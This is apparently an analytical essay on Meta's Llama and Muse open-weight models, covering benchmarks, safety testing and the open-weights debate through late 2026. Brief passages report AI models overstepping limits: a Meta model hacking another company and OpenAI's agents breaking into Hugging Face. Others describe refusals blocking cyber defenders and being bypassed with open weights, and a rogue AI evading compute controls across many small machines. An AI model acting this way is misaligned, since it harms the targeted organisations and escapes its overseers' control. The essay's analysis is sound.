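| MMLU, base models (academic and professional knowledge) | 66.6 | 45.7 | 79.5 | 69.7 |
| MMLU, instruction-tuned | 68.4 | 34.1 | 82.0 | 52.9 |
| HumanEval, instruction-tuned (writing short programs) | 62.2 | 7.9 | 81.7 | 25.6 |
| MATH, instruction-tuned (competition problems) | 30.0 | 3.8 | 50.4 | 11.6 |
| GPQA, instruction-tuned (graduate-level science) | 34.2 | 21.7 | 39.5 | 21.0 |

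Comparing the base models is fairer. Llama 2 70B scored 69.7 on MMLU as a base model but only 52.9 after instruction tuning, so some of the apparent progress in the other rows reflects the tuned Llama 2's poor test scores. Among base models, Llama 3 8B still came within about three points of Llama 2 70B.

Mowshowitz thought the 8B model's scores were "if anything suspiciously high". He argued that with so much training text, there was more reason than usual to worry that it included test questions. He preferred to wait for reports from users.

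Meta had tried to guard against this problem with a new set of 1,800 prompts covering 12 common uses, which it kept from its own modelling teams. Human judges preferred the 70B model's answers to those of Claude Sonnet, Mistral Medium and GPT-3.5, none of which was its developer's best model at the time.

Chatbot Arena offered a harder comparison, in which visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Within weeks, Llama 3 70B reached the top group on the English leaderboard, with more than 50,000 votes. *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), by the site's operator, LMSYS, examines why. Excluding ties, the model won 48% to 51% of its contests against each of five leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

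Llama 3's near-even results varied by the type of prompt. It did best on brainstorming and creative writing and worst on mathematics and translation, and its win rate fell sharply as the prompts got harder. Its answers were also friendlier and more excited than its rivals', but these traits were only slightly more common in the contests it won, so tone alone probably does not explain its ranking. Repeat questions and very active voters made almost no difference. These findings suggest that Llama 3 70B was as pleasant to use as the best models of its day but less capable.

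Zuckerberg himself became sceptical of the Arena. In a 2025 interview quoted by Willison (2025), he said it had been relatively easy for his team to tune a version of a later Llama model to rank near the top.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese developers and were some months behind the strongest closed models. Llama 3 was far behind both, but people still use it. Meta's page for the 8B base model recorded 1.5 million downloads in one month in the summer of 2026.

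### Meta's safety measures

Meta described its approach to safety as "system-level". It trained the instruction-tuned models to refuse some requests, and had people and automated tools try to provoke harmful answers. It also offered developers two separate safeguards. Llama Guard 2 is a model that checks users' prompts and the chatbot's replies for prohibited content. Code Shield filters out insecure code as a model produces it.

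Meta had outside experts test whether Llama 3 gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons than a web search would. The model card describes this test but does not give the result. On cybersecurity, Meta reported that Llama 3 was about as safe as, or safer than, models with similar coding ability. It also said that Llama 3 was much less likely than Llama 2 to refuse harmless requests.

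In the model card, Meta tells developers to assess the remaining risks for their own product and to add safeguards where needed.

Mowshowitz objected that this makes safety a property of each deployment, dependent on what the deployer wants. He was willing to believe that Meta had developed Llama 3 responsibly if it meant to offer the model only through its own service, as OpenAI does with GPT-4, but he did not extend this to publishing the weights. He thought developers who wanted a safe product would probably get one. Other people would trick the released chatbot into misbehaving, but he did not hold that against Meta, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could not prevent it either. He assumed that Meta had no plan for people willing to modify the model and leave out the safeguards, beyond hoping that the model was not very dangerous.

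He thought this hope was reasonable for the two models Meta had released. He believed they added almost no existential risk and called the decision to publish them "highly reasonable", but he worried that Meta might apply the same policy to much stronger models.

Others had already defended open models by arguing that safety is a property of deployments. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published a month before Llama 3, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. They concluded that trying to make models themselves safe would achieve little, and so would restricting open models. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the system around it, so it makes no sense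 to rule out either.

Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about ordinary misuse. A polite email looks the same whether or not it is part of a fraud, so a model cannot always detect the misuse. Their argument is weaker when the information itself is dangerous, as with instructions for a biological weapon. In that case, a developer who puts safeguards only in the surrounding system relies on every user to keep them on.

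### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Patel pressed Zuckerberg on what would stop someone from training the safeguards out of a published model. Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try this and called it an issue. But he thought concentrating AI in a few hands could be as dangerous as spreading it widely. He worried most about an untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger system than anyone else.

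He drew his main argument from computer security. Many people inspect open-source software, find its flaws and share the fixes, which makes banks, hospitals and governments all safer. He expected widely available AI to strengthen everyone's defences in the same way, and that an attacker with a weaker AI would have less success against a system protected by a stronger one.

Patel asked whether biological weapons might be different. Zuckerberg conceded that he was not sure everything worked like software. He suggested that developers could leave certain knowledge out of a model's training, but said that a sufficiently bad actor could still be a risk. The concession matters because defenders can repair software within days, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute.

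Meta also had business reasons. Zuckerberg resented Apple and Google for controlling which features Meta could offer on phones, and he did not want AI companies to gain the same power over Meta. He also hoped outsiders would find cheaper ways to run the models. If Meta was going to spend $100 billion or more on AI, a 10% saving would be worth at least $10 billion.

Zuckerberg said Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities changed qualitatively in a way that made release irresponsible. The test, he said, was whether Meta could mitigate the harmful behaviour it saw. He also said the economics of release would be harder if the model became the product. When Patel suggested that Meta write down in advance which dangerous abilities would rule out a release, Zuckerberg called this "a fair point" but said Meta was concentrating on present harms such as fraud and violence.

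Mowshowitz suspected that he and Zuckerberg might largely agree about which abilities would make a release unwise, which he saw as more reason to name a threshold. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta has reached the point where it should stop, and Meta would decide after spending billions on the model. Zuckerberg was still making the argument about power in 2026, when Platformer criticised him for redefining AI safety as how power is distributed rather than whether people can control the systems they build.

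### Two replies in defence of open models

Mowshowitz also answered two people who were less sceptical of open models than he was. One was the AI researcher Nora Belrose. As he understood the reasoning, open models might make a danger such as bioweapons worse, but keeping models closed would not remove the danger, so the danger was a poor reason to keep them closed. He thought this was usually backwards, because a measure that reduces a danger becomes more valuable when nobody has a full solution. Many harmful acts are already possible for someone with enough public knowledge, but they seldom happen, partly because they take effort and do not occur to most people. An AI that supplies both the idea and the method removes that protection.

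This is a good answer as long as restriction keeps the ability out of reach. If another developer publishes an equally strong model, Meta's restraint achieves little, and the argument instead supports rules that bind every developer.

The other reply came from Andrew Critch, also an AI researcher. He thought the risks of open models were manageable if society secured its large computing facilities, because a rogue AI would then lack the computing power to do the most harm. Mowshowitz thought this would be harder than stopping dangerous models before release. Governments would need much the same controls over large data centres in both cases, and once the weights were public they might also have to monitor personal computers and even phones, because a model could spread its work across many small machines.

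## Meta's open models after Llama 3

In his Llama 3 review, Mowshowitz expected Meta's 8B and 70B models to do no serious harm, though he thought modified versions carried slightly more risk of everyday misuse. He was more interested in the larger model that Meta had previewed.

He thought the chance that Meta could publish that model's weights without direct harm was between 99% and 99.9%, compared with a world in which nobody ever published the weights of a model as strong as GPT-4. Compared with a world in which other developers released their own open models anyway, he put it above 99.9%. He considered the indirect dangers more important and expected OpenAI and others to hurry their own models in response.

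He also predicted who would win and lose, but stressed that he was predicting only the direction of each effect. He considered China the obvious winner, because its companies would get a model close to the best and would never pay Meta for it, whatever the licence said. The corporate losers would be OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, which would have to compete with a free model. He wrote that releasing Llama 4 would "probably" be fine, but that he was not confident.

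### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published the large model on 23 July 2024 as Llama 3.1 405B, together with new versions of the two smaller ones. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times the training compute of the largest Llama 2. The training run used 38% of the 10^26 FLOP above which Biden's executive order required developers to report a run to the government.

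Meta did not overtrain this model as it had the small ones. Its experiments suggested that 405 billion parameters was about the best size for its compute budget. It trained the model on 39 tokens per parameter, roughly double the Chinchilla ratio. About half of the training text was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% other languages. The model could take in 128,000 tokens at once, 16 times as many as Llama 3. Meta also relaxed the licence so that developers could use the model's answers to train other models.

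Mowshowitz suspected that the 8B model's test scores were too good, and one of Meta's experiments shows how much a little test-like text can raise a small model's scores. Near the end of training, developers often switch to a small amount of high-quality text, a step called annealing. When Meta added the practice questions from two mathematics tests during annealing, the 8B model's results improved by 24.0% on one test and 6.4% on the other, while the 405B model's barely changed. Meta says it kept such practice sets out of the annealing data for the models it released, but similar questions may have been in the web pages it used earlier in training.

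On Meta's figures, the large model was close to the best closed models of the time. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

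Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this closeness in days. He counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the earlier date when a closed model with at least as high a score on a common index first became publicly available. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, counting from the release of GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025, was 130 days behind.

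Meta also tested whether the model would help an attacker. In one study, 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, tried one hacking challenge using only the internet, then another of similar difficulty using the model as well. The model made no significant difference to their performance. In a second study, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictional chemical or biological attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3 with search tools. Experts who graded the plans found no significant advantage for the teams with the model.

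Groups this small could miss a moderate effect, and writing a plan is far from building a weapon. But in the hacking study, everyone used the model in the second round, after some practice, and still did not do significantly better, which makes the result more convincing.

More than two years later, no publicly known catastrophe involves a Llama 3 model, so Mowshowitz was right about the 8B and 70B. His percentages for the large model are not testable. A release without a disaster was very likely whether the chance of safety was 99% or 99.9%, so seeing no disaster shifts the odds between the two figures by less than 1%.

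The comparison with other open releases can't be tested numerically either, but the reasoning behind it looks sound. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published V3, which beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of DeepSeek's tests. If Meta had kept its model closed, the public would probably have had an equally strong model five months later.

### Use by Chinese military researchers

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT from an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned the model to gather intelligence and answer questions for military decision-makers.

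Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing over a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. Days later it announced it would make Llama available to American national security agencies and their contractors, an exception to its ban on military uses.

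ChatBIT is the best-known case of a hostile military using Llama. It supports Mowshowitz's remark about licences, because Meta had forbidden this use and could do nothing about it. But it is thin evidence of harm, because the researchers started from a model weaker than anything in the Llama 3 family and trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and Reuters could not confirm what the chatbot could do.

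### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. Both used a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, so a large model takes less computation to run. The bigger one, Maverick, had 400 billion parameters, of which 17 billion were active at a time. Meta also previewed a far larger model, Behemoth, but never released it.

The reception was poor. Meta had advertised a second-place ranking for Maverick on Chatbot Arena, but it had submitted an "experimental" version, tuned for conversation, that the public could not download. The site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. When they added the version Meta had published, it ranked 32nd. Users also complained of uneven results. Meta blamed these on early faults in the software that ran the model, and denied a rumour that it had trained on test questions.

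Zuckerberg later said this tuned model had been relatively easy to make. He told Patel that the published Maverick was not tuned for the Arena, and that Meta preferred to judge its models by how much people valued them in its products. His account explains why the two versions ranked so differently, but not why Meta had promoted the ranking of a model nobody could download.

Mowshowitz had been saying since Llama 2 that Llama 4 was the release that might worry him, though he guessed it would probably be fine. That guess was correct, but it was also easier to get right than he had expected, because Llama 4 was a smaller advance in ability than he had in mind.

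### From Llama to Muse

In mid-2025 Zuckerberg put Meta's AI work under a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. His statements about openness became more guarded. When Llama 3.1 came out, he wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". In July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He had already told Patel in 2024 that he would not release some models, but he now gave this principle more prominence.

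The new group kept its first models, Muse Spark, closed. On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favour of open models, repeating his argument about concentrated power. The same day, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and can run on a home computer with one graphics card. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, notes that Muse Glimmer was released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with few conditions.

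Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each model met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The board's power over the criteria partly meets Patel and Mowshowitz's wish for advance thresholds, provided that the public can see the criteria and the board is willing to block a model Meta has spent billions on.

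The essay came days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI development. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable than today's models. His question applies equally to closed models, since OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents.

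Meta made its current policy clearer in October. On the 12th it released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full through its own paid services. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls them the company's most capable models. Meta would not say whether it would ever publish their weights, though Wang told Axios that Meta was "still committed to open source" (Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). On the 15th Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a weaker model.

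According to Kitson, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, which Meta now does too.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two linked desktop computers. Meta gave this version extra safety training, a change of emphasis from Llama 3's separate safeguards, and said the model met the thresholds in the company's risk framework. The training should make the model safer for people who use it unmodified, though others can still try to remove its effects by fine-tuning.

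Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with added safety training, and that this training lowered its score on a leading index of ability by about one point. He is more critical of the licence. Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta, and products must display "Built with Muse". The terms also cover the model's output, so developers cannot be sure whether they may train other models on it. He expects many users to ignore these terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

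### The Chinese lead

By the time Meta returned to open weights, Chinese developers were well ahead. Excluding Muse Spark Open and another American model announced that week, Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open models better than any Western one. He estimated that these two American models had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Muse Spark Open was briefly the best American open model, until Amazon released a stronger one, Ergo, on 1 December.

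On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka found that a closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. For Ergo, the figure was 177 days. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. These figures compare models the public can use. Developers also have unreleased models, so the full gap is larger.

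Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and put it four to seven months behind. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months. The US institute, then called CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

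Mowshowitz's forecast that China would be the big winner is therefore right about who gained, but Llama 3.1 405B may have had little to do with it. He expected Chinese companies to use Meta's model to train better ones. The leading Chinese companies trained strong models of their own. When DeepSeek released R1, it also fine-tuned two smaller Llama models on R1's answers, so in that case a Chinese model was used to train Meta's. Chinese developers may have learned from Llama in ways they did not publish, which makes it hard to test whether Meta's model helped them as he predicted.

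The forecast about corporate losers has fared worse. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. Anthropic might have earned even more without free competition, and Mowshowitz had predicted only the direction of the effect, but a company growing like this is hard to call a loser. Too many other things affect Google's and Microsoft's businesses for anyone to isolate the effect of one model.

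He may yet be right about open models in general. Cloutier and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, and that some investors worried about closed developers' profits. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service had handled in late March.

This competition benefits customers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed one at 60% of the price. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long campaigned for open software, also gives examples that have little to do with price. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, under terms that leave the recordings with the communities that provided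 them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium went further than Meta ever has by releasing its training data and code along with the weights, so that other researchers can study how the model was made.

### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop, the agency said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the agency did not consider them novel, and ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

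This is better evidence of harm from open models than anything connected with Llama. It also fits Mowshowitz's answer to Belrose that a model can do damage by making a known crime easier to commit. But the report does not isolate the effect of open weights, because some of the attackers used resold access instead. The report does not implicate Meta either, because the leading open models for cyber tasks were Chinese, and withholding Llama would not have kept those models from attackers.

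The lag between closed and open models seems to matter. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models are four to seven months behind, they would have reached that level between August and November, giving defenders with access to the closed models those months to find and fix weaknesses. Zuckerberg's 2026 essay relies on a similar head start. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* describes his proposal to give the government early access to the strongest models so that engineers can repair important systems, without delaying public releases.

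Defenders have also used open models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open model. It said closed models were unsuitable because their developers restrict cybersecurity work, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Refusals meant to stop attackers can also block the people defending against them, but someone with a model's weights can get around those refusals.

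Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded from this that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Each view fits some defenders, since Hugging Face employs AI engineers who could use an open model during an attack and most hospitals do not. The same article reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk cover certain closed frontier models but, so far, no open ones.
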